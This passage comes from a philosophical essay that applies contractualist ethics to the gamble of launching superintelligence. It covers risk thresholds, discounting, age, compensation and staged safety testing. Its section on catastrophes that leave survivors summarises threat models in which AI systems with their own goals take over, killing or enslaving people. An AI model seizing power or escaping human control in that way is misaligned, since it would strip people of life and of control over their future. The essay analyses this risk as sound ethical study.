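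When the death rate is constant, life expectancy is one divided by that rate, so *m*₀ is 1/40 and *m*₁ is 1/1,400 or 1/60. If success also made life twice as good, the 33% threshold would double to 67%, but the 97% threshold, already close to 100%, would rise only to 99%.

In a footnote, Bostrom says that *x* could also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. The formula therefore gives the same result for a 97% chance of killing everyone as for a policy that is certain to kill a random 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years. Ex post contractualists have to accept that policy if they compare only the size of individual losses, one against one, because each victim loses 40 years and each survivor would lose 1,360 years from a ban. To reject it, as one would expect them to, they must also give weight to how badly off the victims end up, as Scanlon did for the Losers.

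### What a very long life is worth

The 97% figure counts a year of life several centuries from now as equal to next year. Many people care less about distant years, and Bostrom allows for this with a discount rate, usually 3% a year. In his model, this has the same effect as adding 3 percentage points to the yearly death rate. The threshold for launching now rather than never becomes

1 − (0.0007 + 0.03) / (0.025 + 0.03) ≈ 44%.

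With a discount rate of 1.5%, it is about 61%.

People may also value extra years less as they get more of them. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them immediately. He models this caution with a standard function from economics and bases its degree on health research. A person with that degree of caution would refuse the coin flip but still accept a 40% risk of immediate death to double her remaining years. That is probably a much higher risk than most people would accept.

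We can work out what more cautious people should think of the larger gamble. To get from 40 years to 1,400, we have to double 40 a little more than five times. With a function of this kind, each doubling justifies the same risk, so the whole gain is worth about five such gambles in a row. Without any discounting of later years, the results are as follows:

| Highest risk of death she would accept to double her remaining life | Highest risk she should accept for 1,400 years instead of 40 |
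|---|---|
| 50% | 97% |
| 40% | 93% |
| 10% | 42% |
| 5% | 23% |
| 1% | 5% |

Bostrom concludes that even substantial risk aversion doesn't radically change his results. This is true for the level of risk aversion he assumes, but not for the people in the last two rows, who don't seem unreasonable. Someone content with her life may have little interest in risking it for a much longer one.

Ex ante contractualists then have to decide whose attitude to risk counts. If the value of each person's prospects depends on her own attitude, some of the world's eight billion people will surely find a 5% risk of death too high, and the launch will not be in everyone's interest. Contractualists could instead assume a typical attitude, since they attach complaints to standpoints rather than to people with individual quirks. But being very careful with one's life is hardly a quirk, and it isn't obvious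 that the typical person is as willing to take risks as the health research suggests.

The answer also depends on whether AI would bring longer lives or mainly more money. The economist Charles Jones has studied this in several models, which Bostrom summarizes. As people get richer, an extra dollar does less for them, but an extra year of life remains valuable. A rich society therefore has reason to spend more on health and safety, and sometimes to hold back growth. In a 2024 paper, Jones considers an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. How long a utilitarian planner should run it depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value. If the AI also reduces mortality, the planner should tolerate far more risk.

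Jones's planner adds up everyone's well-being, so the result doesn't show whether each person gains. But the same reasoning suggests that people who are already well off would be the first to lose. If AI made people richer without making them live longer, the well off would be risking their lives for very little, while someone in extreme poverty might still find it worth the risk.

### Old, sick and poor patients

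The average person can gain from a launch that makes others worse off. Suppose that success would add 20 years to everyone's life and that the risk of failure is 30%. Someone with *L* years left gains only if the risk is below 20 / (*L* + 20), which gives very different thresholds at different ages:

| Years left without AI | Expected years with a 30% risk | Gain or loss | Highest risk worth taking |
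|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20.3 | +11.3 | 69% |
| 40 | 42 | +2 | 33% |
| 70 | 63 | −7 | 22% |

The average person, with 40 years left, gains two, but a child with 70 years left loses seven. The surgery analogy fits an old person with heart trouble much better than a healthy child.

If success brought 1,400 years of life, age would hardly matter to the choice between now and never. The child should accept any risk below 95%, and the old person any risk below 99%. But a discount rate of 3% lowers these thresholds to 31% for the child and 78% for the old person. The child's 31% may still be too high, because her risk of dying in the model is the same every year, whereas few children actually die young. If she were sure to live exactly 70 more years, her threshold at the same discount rate would be about 10%.

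A contractualist need not forbid every launch that is bad for the child. At a 30% risk, launching would shorten her life expectancy by seven years, but it would lengthen that of the person with nine years left by more than eleven. If these two people had the only complaints, an ex ante contractualist who compares expected losses would permit the launch at any risk below about 34%. But the developers would then have to justify it to the child by saying that somebody else had more at stake, because they could no longer say that they were acting in her interest.

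Bostrom recognizes these conflicts. Other things being equal, he thinks, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should want superintelligence sooner than people who are comfortable and secure, because they have less to lose and may not live long enough to wait for better odds. He adds that giving priority to people who are worse off favors an earlier launch than weighing everyone's interests equally. People in poor countries are younger on average, which alone would favor a later launch, but their lives are also shorter, and he finds that on average they have fewer years left than people in rich countries.

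This argument for speed assumes that the old are worse off than the young. An 80-year-old has fewer years left than a ten-year-old but has already lived many more. Bostrom doesn't think having lived less gives someone a stronger claim. He imagines a ten-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without a treatment that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose, and it seems wrong to say the ten-year-old should get it just because he is younger.

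Bostrom also rejects what he calls the "full cup" view, that it is bad to die before about 70 but not much better to live far beyond that. If so, old people have little to lose from a failed launch, while children could lose most of a normal life, so we should wait significantly longer. Bostrom suspects that the view appeals to people because old age now often brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives even in poor health, but it doesn't show that an 80-year-old's claim to another twenty years is as strong as a child's claim to grow up.

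People also care about their families. A grandmother might prefer to delay AI for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want it sooner for hers. Bostrom expects the two concerns to roughly cancel out.

### Better than which alternative?

So far the alternative to launching has been never to launch at all. But contractualists must also consider a later and more careful launch.

Bostrom has a formula for how long to wait. Suppose the risk of failure is now *p*₀ and safety research reduces it at a continuous rate *r*. The delay that maximizes life expectancy is

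*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or no delay if this is negative. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. Waiting pays until the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*), wherever it started.

We can also apply the formula to people of different ages. Suppose that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year, so that *r* is about 0.105, and that success brings 1,400 years:

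| Years left without AI | Risk at which she should stop waiting | Best delay if the risk is now 20% | Best delay if the risk is now 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 51% | None | None |
| 40 | 19% | 8 months | 9 years |
| 70 | 11% | 5 years | 14 years |

All three would rather launch now than never, but no launch date is best for all of them, so ex ante Pareto doesn't determine when to launch.

If the risk is now 20%, the child would lose about 35 years in expectation from an immediate launch, compared with the delay that is best for her. The person with nine years left would lose about 430 years in expectation from that delay, because she would probably die before the launch. So an ex ante contractualist who compares complaints one against one has to launch now. Even at a 50% risk, someone with a single year to live would have a stronger complaint against waiting than any child has against launching.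 A few dying people could thus determine when the whole world launches, however many children would be safer if everyone waited. Contractualists can avoid this uncomfortable result by letting relevant complaints add up. They can also avoid it to some extent by discounting distant years, since most of the years that the dying stand to lose are centuries away.

A short delay looks better in Bostrom's more detailed models. He expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system with the necessary abilities, because researchers can then study the real system. In many of these models, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment.

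Even most old people would gain from the pause if research went fast enough during it. At a 20% risk, someone with nine years left should want at least a brief pause if research was reducing the risk by more than about 36% a year, while for someone with one year left the rate would have to exceed 98%. If research was fast enough, deploying the system at once would be worse for nearly everyone than pausing briefly. Developers who skipped the pause could not justify this by saying that people were still better off than if nobody had ever built the system.

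Another option is to let the launch date depend on safety tests. In one of Bostrom's models, developers initially think the risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. A system's chance of failing a test equals its risk. If developers ran one test at the start, a pass would lower the average to about 20% and a failure would raise it to about 80%. Launching after good results and waiting after bad ones is clearly better than fixing the date in advance, provided that the people in charge are willing to act on the results. Frick's decomposition test would also rule out a launch by developers who ignored a failed safety test.

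Superintelligence may not be the only way to slow aging. Bostrom imagines that we become confident that other medical advances, perhaps using specialized AI, will slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now, and it might make sense to wait that long.

These results assume that somebody can choose the launch date for the whole world. Since nobody can, Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. A badly planned pause might move the work to less careful countries or into secret military programs, or turn into a permanent ban. He is more favorable to a pause in which the leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions, though he notes that leads currently last only a few months.

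A contractualist should accept that an alternative counts only if people can bring it about. Each company in a race may be right that pausing alone would achieve little because its rivals would carry on. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer 2026) analyzes this kind of choice as a game in which two parties decide at the same time whether to start recursive self-improvement, a process in which an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one still. Contractualists judge the principle that permits both parties to go ahead, and people could reject that principle if a joint pause was feasible and would give them better prospects. The race might therefore be wrong even if neither party could make anyone safer by stopping alone.

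### Whose probabilities?

These thresholds can be compared with actual estimates of the risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collects several that drew wide attention in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on AI, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes extinction, and Elon Musk has put it as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes short of extinction. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer for something like extinction was 5%, or 10% on one version of the question, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

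All of these figures are far below 97%. Even 20% is just under the child's threshold of 22% when success adds 20 years. But someone who would risk no more than a 1% chance of death to double her remaining life should reject any risk above 5%, even for 1,400 years.

The thresholds also assume that everyone receives the full benefit unless everyone dies. If the child had only an even chance of receiving the 20 extra years in a world that avoided catastrophe, her threshold would fall from 22% to about 13%. The possibility that people would survive but lose their freedom or livelihoods would lower it further.

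Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that estimates like Hubinger's sound scientific but have no data behind them. Conitzer argues that we don't even have clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes of recursive self-improvement. If that is right, anyone who wants to justify the risk by its expected value has a serious problem, because they need probabilities for the benefits as well as for the catastrophe. They could perhaps show that a person gains on every reasonable estimate. That is possible if success is worth 1,400 years and people are fairly willing to take risks, but much harder if success is worth only 20.

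Asking whether people would agree to the risk, each using her own estimates, may not let us avoid the numbers, because such agreement may justify nothing. Mongin (2015) explains why in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*. In his example, everyone in a small, traditional country wants a bridge to its fast-growing neighbor. One group hopes the bridge will bring in foreign goods and people and sweep away the old way of life. The other group wants to keep the old way of life and expects the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. The two groups disagree about both what the bridge will do and what would be good.

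Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity*. He argues that an outside decision-maker needs reasons for preferring the bridge, that people's preference for it isn't itself such a reason, and that the reasons behind their preference conflict. So the decision-maker has no grounds for either following or opposing the unanimous preference.

People could agree about AI in the same way. Suppose one woman hopes that AI will end paid work and thinks this is 80% likely, while her neighbor dreads the end of paid work and thinks it is 20% likely. Each gives a value of 1 to the outcome she wants, 0 to the other outcome and 0.5 to a world without AI. Both expect a value of 0.8 from AI, so both favor it. But if we use a single probability *p* that AI will end paid work, the first woman expects *p* and her neighbor expects 1 − *p*. These can't both be greater than 0.5, so no single probability makes AI a good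 bet for both women.

This objection doesn't apply to Frick, who assesses everyone's prospects on the available evidence. Mongin himself distinguishes the claim that everyone prefers an option from the claim that everyone would be better off under it, and ex ante contractualists rely on something closer to the second. But they then need a common estimate of the risk, and people can't agree on one.

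Even when people agree about a probability, they may be wrong in a way an observer could detect. Mongin describes an urn that contains mostly black balls. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Suppose a tenth of the balls are white and both people happen to draw a white one. Each thinks there is only a 10% chance that the other did too, and so only a 10% chance that the total number of white balls drawn is even. An observer who hears that both consider an even total unlikely can work out that each drew a white ball, and should therefore be certain that the total is even.

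AI companies that keep their safety findings to themselves could put people in a similar position. Each company might see one warning sign and dismiss it as a fluke, even though anyone who knew about all the signs would be alarmed. The companies might then all agree that the risk is small, but their agreement would be weak evidence.

### Preferences and consent

People disagree about AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll. The result doesn't show that AI is bad for those people in expectation, since people sometimes prefer what is bad for them, as in Mongin's example of a smoker who would rather not quit. It also doesn't show that they want no AI at all. They may prefer slower development, which a choice between AI now and never leaves out.

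In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes Bostrom for mostly ignoring what people want. He suspects that the average person would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. Even if people are confused about their own interests, Häggström considers it unacceptably paternalistic to try to give them radical life extension at a very high risk of killing them all. He is especially troubled that Bostrom says nothing about consent.

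Contractualists don't require actual consent. But if Häggström is right about the average person, the refusal is evidence of how much people value the life they already have compared with a much longer one. That would place them near the bottom of the table of attitudes to risk, where even 1,400 years doesn't justify a 10% risk.

Häggström's earlier paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), compares AI companies to a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping a drawbridge as it opens, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Unlike the companies, the driver asks the passengers first. Häggström admits that we can't simply extend informed consent from medicine to projects that affect everyone, because no large project could go ahead if each person had a veto. Instead, he wants well-informed democratic consent, and in his reply to Bostrom he asks for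 the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

A majority vote would make the decision more legitimate, but it wouldn't show that each person benefits. The old and the sick could outvote the young, or the other way around, and a contractualist would still have to justify the result to the people who lost the vote.

Häggström also reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a 2% risk of extinction from AI development, a number he calls his "Faust parameter", partly because AI might save us from other dangers. Häggström says only that his own number is far below the present risk, which he puts at more than 10%. He warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, because the risks of successive releases accumulate. A person deciding whether AI development is a good bet for her has to compare the total risk with the total benefit.

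His other main complaint is that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whom many people alive today care about. It is unclear how far contractualists can take this concern into account. The loss of people who would have lived in a thousand years isn't a harm to anyone now alive. But someone who hopes to have children, or who has spent her life on work that others are meant to continue, would lose something of her own if humanity died out. A fair estimate of what she stands to lose would have to include more than the years left in her own life. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for their relatives and friends, but only for those who are already alive.

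## What sharing the gains changes under each view

Whether AI is a good bet for someone depends on how much of the benefit would reach her. Take a child with 70 years left to live, and suppose that a launch has a 40% chance of killing everyone. If she cares only about the length of her life, she gains only if

(1 − 0.4) × *B* > 70 years,

where *B* is how long she can expect to live after a successful launch. *B* must therefore be more than about 117 years, or 47 more than she has now. If success made the developers rich but left her life as it was, *B* would be 70 and the launch would cost her 28 years in expectation.

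If the developers did not share the gains with the child, they could not say that they had acted in her interest, and a shareholder who misses out on a fortune has a weaker complaint than a child who loses 28 years. A much smaller risk might still be justifiable without sharing. A one-in-a-million chance of killing her would shorten her life by about 37 minutes in expectation, and ex ante contractualists who let planes fly over Amish farms should presumably let a company impose that risk for its own benefit. The ex ante case for a risk depends more on sharing the gains as the risk gets larger.

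The ex ante view depends less on how the developers share the gains. If success means the 1,400-year lives that Bostrom assumes, it would add 1,330 years to the child's life. Even at a 40% risk of death, the launch is then good for her in expectation if success gives her just a 4% chance of those extra years. Suppose the developers planned a lottery that gave the treatment to one person in 25 and nothing to anyone else. The launch would still be good for her beforehand, although it might kill everybody and 24 out of 25 people would get nothing from a success. Someone who values every year equally has no reason to prefer 53 extra years for everyone to this lottery, since the average gain is the same. She does have a reason if distant years matter less to her, and an ex ante contractualist can then reject the lottery on her behalf.

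An ex post contractualist who counted only the size of gains and losses couldn't object on behalf of the people who gain nothing, because equal shares would take more than 1,200 years from each winner and give each of the others 53.

### Catastrophes that leave survivors

Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) expected people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they built it without better ways of making it do what they intend. He wrote that "most people could die" in that case.

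The word "most" implies that some people would survive, and Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives a rough guess at how many. If AI systems with their own goals took over, about half of the people now alive would die in expectation, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25%. Keeping humans alive would probably take less than a billionth of the resources these systems could eventually control, so even a very slight concern for us might be enough for them to do it. But they might kill many people to take or keep power.

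When a catastrophe would kill only some people and nobody can tell who, each person's risk is the chance of the catastrophe multiplied by the share of people it would kill, but the chance that somebody dies is still the chance of the catastrophe. So the two views, which agree when everyone would die together, disagree again. The table assumes a 10% chance of catastrophe, 40 years left for everyone, and the same number of extra years for everyone who survives. In the ex post column, complaints are discounted by the chance that someone will die and compared one against one.

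| Share of people the catastrophe would kill | Each person's risk | Extra years needed, ex ante | Extra years needed, ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10% | 4.4 years | 4.4 years |
| Half | 5% | 2.1 years | 4 years |
| One in 100 | 0.1% | 15 days | 4 years |

If Redwood Research's guess is about right, the disagreement is fairly small, since the ex post view requires roughly twice the benefit that the ex ante view does. For a catastrophe that would kill one person in a hundred, it requires a hundred times as much. Both views have uncomfortable implications. The ex ante contractualist would run a 10% risk of 80 million deaths to give everyone else 15 more days of life, while the ex post contractualist requires about the same benefit whether 80 million or eight billion people would die.

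The table also assumes that survivors enjoy the gains. They probably wouldn't after a takeover, because Redwood Research expects any humans left alive to have lost all power over their future. Wilkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year* that Christiano mentioned enslavement alongside death in a lecture. If the survivors of a failed launch lose too, a launch benefits everyone if it succeeds and nobody if it fails.

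The argument from full information has no more force when a takeover leaves some people alive but powerless than when everyone dies. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's informed guardians disagreed because one boy was going to gain while the other lost. Guardians who knew that such a takeover was coming would all want to stop the launch, whether the person they represented would live or die. Otsuka's discounting rule still gives a stricter answer than the ex ante view.

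Other catastrophes would produce both winners and losers. Redwood Research points out that failed takeover attempts could also kill many people, for example through a pandemic. The survivors might then regain control, build safer systems and live for centuries. If so, they would benefit from a program that had killed other people, which is the pattern ex post contractualists object to.

### Paying the people who lose

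One response to such a pattern is to make the winners compensate the losers. Endörfer argues that the ex post view, unlike the ex ante view, can explain why they should.

Endörfer's main example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies. Debris falls off a plane and injures Jeb so badly that he loses his left arm. Ten million people live under flight paths without benefiting from air travel, and each has a one in a million chance of such an injury in their lifetime, so everyone could foresee about ten victims. Rahul Kumar would permit commercial flights on condition that airlines take due care and that anyone they injure has a claim to compensation. Endörfer asks whether an ex ante contractualist is entitled to the compensation condition.

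Some compensation is easy to justify, for the same reason as a small tax on flights for the farmers' benefit. The difficulty lies in what form it takes. Suppose that $500,000 would fully make up for the loss of an arm. One scheme pays that sum to each victim. Another pays 50 cents to everyone who lives under a flight path and nothing more to the injured. The two are worth the same beforehand, since

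1/1,000,000 × $500,000 = $0.50.

If the second scheme paid a dollar instead, someone who judges gambles by expected value should prefer it. The ex ante contractualist would then have to tell Jeb, after the accident, that he has already received his dollar. Endörfer calls this the callousness objection.

On the ex post view, Jeb's complaint depends on how he ends up, so only a payment that reaches him after the injury can weaken it. If $500,000 leaves him no worse off than he would have been without planes, the strongest remaining complaint belongs to the passengers, who would lose a great deal from a ban. The ex post view therefore becomes much less restrictive, because it can permit dangerous activities as long as somebody fully compensates the people harmed.

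Saying that people fear going uncompensated or dislike gambles does little to help the ex ante contractualist. Endörfer answers that a somewhat larger flat payment would make up for both. Offering Jeb both the 50 cents and the $500,000 doesn't help either, because a flat payment of one dollar is worth just as much beforehand.

Frick's decomposition test seems to offer a better reply. Once Jeb has lost his arm, whether to pay him is a separate decision that needs its own justification. If 100 million passengers shared the cost, each would pay half a cent, and none of them could reasonably refuse.

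Endörfer doesn't discuss this use of the test, but he considers a similar reply, that we have a general duty to aid people in need. He thinks this reply leads to a dilemma. If the duty only requires first aid and a ride to the hospital, the ex ante view is still callous. If it requires aid worth as much as $500,000, ex post contractualists can permit flying too, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage of forbidding less.

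The second half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks, because generous aid removes the difference between the views only for injuries that money can compensate for. If the debris had killed Jeb, no aid could have helped him, and Endörfer accepts that the ex post view would then forbid flights whose passengers had nothing comparable at stake. The ex ante view would still permit those flights.

A better objection is that a duty of aid doesn't explain why the passengers in particular should pay. Jeb would have the same claim on them if he had lost his arm to lightning. Many people would say that the passengers owe him more than that because their flights injured him. The ex post view explains this well, since it holds that flying is justifiable to Jeb only if someone compensates him. An ex ante contractualist could answer that making airlines liable gives them a reason to inspect their planes,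 which improves everyone's prospects. But Endörfer assumes that the airlines already take every precaution, so this reason doesn't apply in his example. He has found a real gap in the ex ante view, though a narrower one than the word "callous" suggests.

### When the victims are dead

Jeb gets nothing from aviation, but everyone who bears the AI risk might share in the gains. Those gains are rather like the flat payment, because people get them for bearing the risk and those who are harmed get nothing extra. They are worse in one respect, since Jeb keeps his dollar whatever happens, while a person whom AI kills never gets the long life that was supposed to justify the risk. Any compensation for her would have to come in advance, as Morgan-Knapp noted, perhaps as better medicine from earlier systems or a dividend from the companies' profits.

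On the ex post view, sharing the gains can't answer the complaint of someone who dies, since Endörfer treats death as a harm for which no compensation is possible. The survivors could support the victim's children, which could answer the children's own complaint. On the ex ante view, the assurance of that support would slightly improve the prospects of the many people who would value it beforehand, as buyers of life insurance do.

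Compensating the victims may be impossible after a large catastrophe. A hundred million passengers can easily pay for ten lost arms, but if half of humanity died, there would be only one survivor to pay for each victim. Endörfer allows people to object to a principle that would make them pay too much compensation, and he thinks ex post contractualists should usually prohibit an activity when compensation is that expensive. After an AI takeover, the survivors would have nothing to pay with.

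But he would not prohibit every activity that might kill someone. He calls a harm foreseeable only if it is close to certain that somebody will suffer it, and he lets ex post contractualists discount complaints about less likely harms. A 10% chance of an AI catastrophe is far below that threshold. This is a strange place to draw the line, because it makes ten lost arms foreseeable but not a 10% chance of four billion deaths.

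He would also permit an activity that prevents more deaths than it causes, as a speeding ambulance does, and AI might meet that condition. A 5% risk of death for eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about that many people now die every six and a half years. A system that ended most deaths from disease and aging ten years sooner could therefore save more people than it killed, in expectation. But this argument holds only if the deaths on each side are comparable, and an ex post contractualist may not think that an 85-year-old who dies of heart failure loses as much as a ten-year-old who dies in a takeover.

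Endörfer's argument applies more easily to people whom AI harms without killing. Suppose that AI will eliminate some trades, that nobody can tell which, and that cheaper goods give every worker an expected net gain. An ex ante contractualist who looks only at prospects could say that the workers who lost their livelihoods had already received fair compensation for the risk. An ex post contractualist would want the winners to compensate them for their loss. These victims are alive and the winners can afford to pay, so the choice between the two views would make a practical difference.

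Full compensation isn't always enough to make an act permissible. Endörfer imagines someone who loads five rounds into a six-chambered gun, aims at a stranger's legs, pulls the trigger and pays in full for any injury. Ex ante and ex post contractualists can both condemn this, because they also let people object to unfair treatment and to threats to their autonomy, whatever the effects on their well-being. People could make the same kind of objection to a company that exposed them to a 40% risk of death without asking, and a share of the gains would not answer it. But Frick's officials don't ask the children before vaccinating them either, so a contractualist who relied on this objection would have to explain when it is wrong to accept a gamble on someone else's behalf.

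### Deciding in stages

The decomposition test applies to each new AI system separately, so a justification that was good enough at the start may not be good enough later.

Suppose a successful launch would give the child 140 years instead of 70. At a 40% risk, launching gives her 0.6 × 140 = 84 years in expectation, which is better than 70. Now suppose the 40% is an average of two equally likely risks, 20% and 60%, and tests on the finished system will show which is correct. If the risk turns out to be 60%, launching would give her only 56 years in expectation. Launching may then no longer be permissible, even though building the system was in her interest.

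The child would have wanted them to follow this rule from the start. If they launch after a good result and stop for good after a bad one, her life expectancy at the outset is

1/2 × (0.8 × 140) + 1/2 × 70 = 91 years.

A company that commits to launching regardless of the test results gives her only 84, and she can reject that commitment before anyone runs a test.

These figures assume that the developers will still be able to stop. Christiano doubts this, saying in an interview (*Paul Christiano*, Patel 2026) that security at the leading labs is so weak that if a company held back a dangerous system, someone might well steal it or the methods for building it. He wants the labs to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their secrets. If stopping worked only half the time, the child's 91 years would fall to 87.5, and if it never worked, they would return to 84. Developers who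 expect to lose the ability to stop therefore can't use it to justify the next step, and if they could secure their systems first, the child can ask them to do so.

The estimated risk can also rise without a formal test. In September, Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over the following year at 4%, stressing that this was a subjective judgment, not a model's output. By mid-November he told Patel that the risk of a takeover within a year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". In the lecture that Wilkins reported, Christiano put the risk of a wider range of disasters at perhaps 20%. Someone who had accepted a step in September because of the 4% estimate would need a new justification to go further in November.

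Benefits that people have already received can make a further step harder to justify. The child keeps them whether or not the company builds its next system, so they don't count in favor of building it, and they give her more to lose. If medicines from earlier systems had raised her life expectancy from 70 years to 100, a launch with a 40% risk would have to give her about 167 years if she survived, instead of 117.

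The decomposition test also ignores risks that people have already survived, which can favor developers who should never have started. Suppose that a child would live 70 years without a new system and 110 if it succeeds, but that training it has a 10% chance of killing everyone and launching it has a further one in three chance. Her chance of surviving both steps is 0.9 × 2/3 = 60%, so the whole project gives her an expected 66 years and the developers shouldn't begin. But if they train the system anyway and everyone survives, the launch alone gives her about 73 expected years. The test therefore forbids the training but permits the launch afterward. This is probably right as advice about the launch, since stopping can no longer undo the earlier risk, but it means that the test protects people only if somebody enforces it before training.

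Tests may also show who is in danger. Suppose everyone has 40 years left to live, and launching an AI system would kill one person in 20 and give everyone else 20 more years. As long as nobody knows who would die, the launch raises each person's life expectancy from 40 years to 0.95 × 60 = 57. Then tests reveal that all the victims would be in one country, where the system would bring down the power grid, cutting off the hospitals and the water supply. Each victim would lose 40 years and nobody else would gain more than 20, so an ex ante contractualist must now call off the launch. An ex post contractualist would have rejected it from the start, because it was already certain that people would die.

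A promise to launch regardless of who turned out to be in danger would be what Suikkanen calls an ex ante rule, like the lottery for medical experiments. The decomposition test rules out acting on such a promise. Before any tests to identify the victims, each person can expect 57 years if the developers launch in ignorance, but only 40 if they identify the victims and then have to stop. Awkwardly, everyone therefore has a reason to hope that the developers don't run the tests. Frick excuses officials from tests that cost too much, but here even a free test would be against everyone's interest.

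If the developers could use the result to protect the people in danger, for instance by strengthening the power grid first, everyone would want the test. The problem remains when nothing can protect them, but Steuwer's version of the ex ante view avoids it. On that version, doomed people have a full complaint even if nobody has identified them, so the developers would not gain permission by staying ignorant.

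Steuwer also recalls a story, since debunked, that Churchill knew the Germans were about to bomb Coventry and let it happen to protect the secrecy of British intelligence that was supposed to help win the war and reduce total deaths. When the story came out, people treated it as a grave accusation. Steuwer thinks this is because Churchill would have doomed the people of Coventry to spare others who faced only a risk. Developers who learned which country their system would devastate, and launched it anyway, would face the same accusation even if everyone there once had good reason to want the system built.
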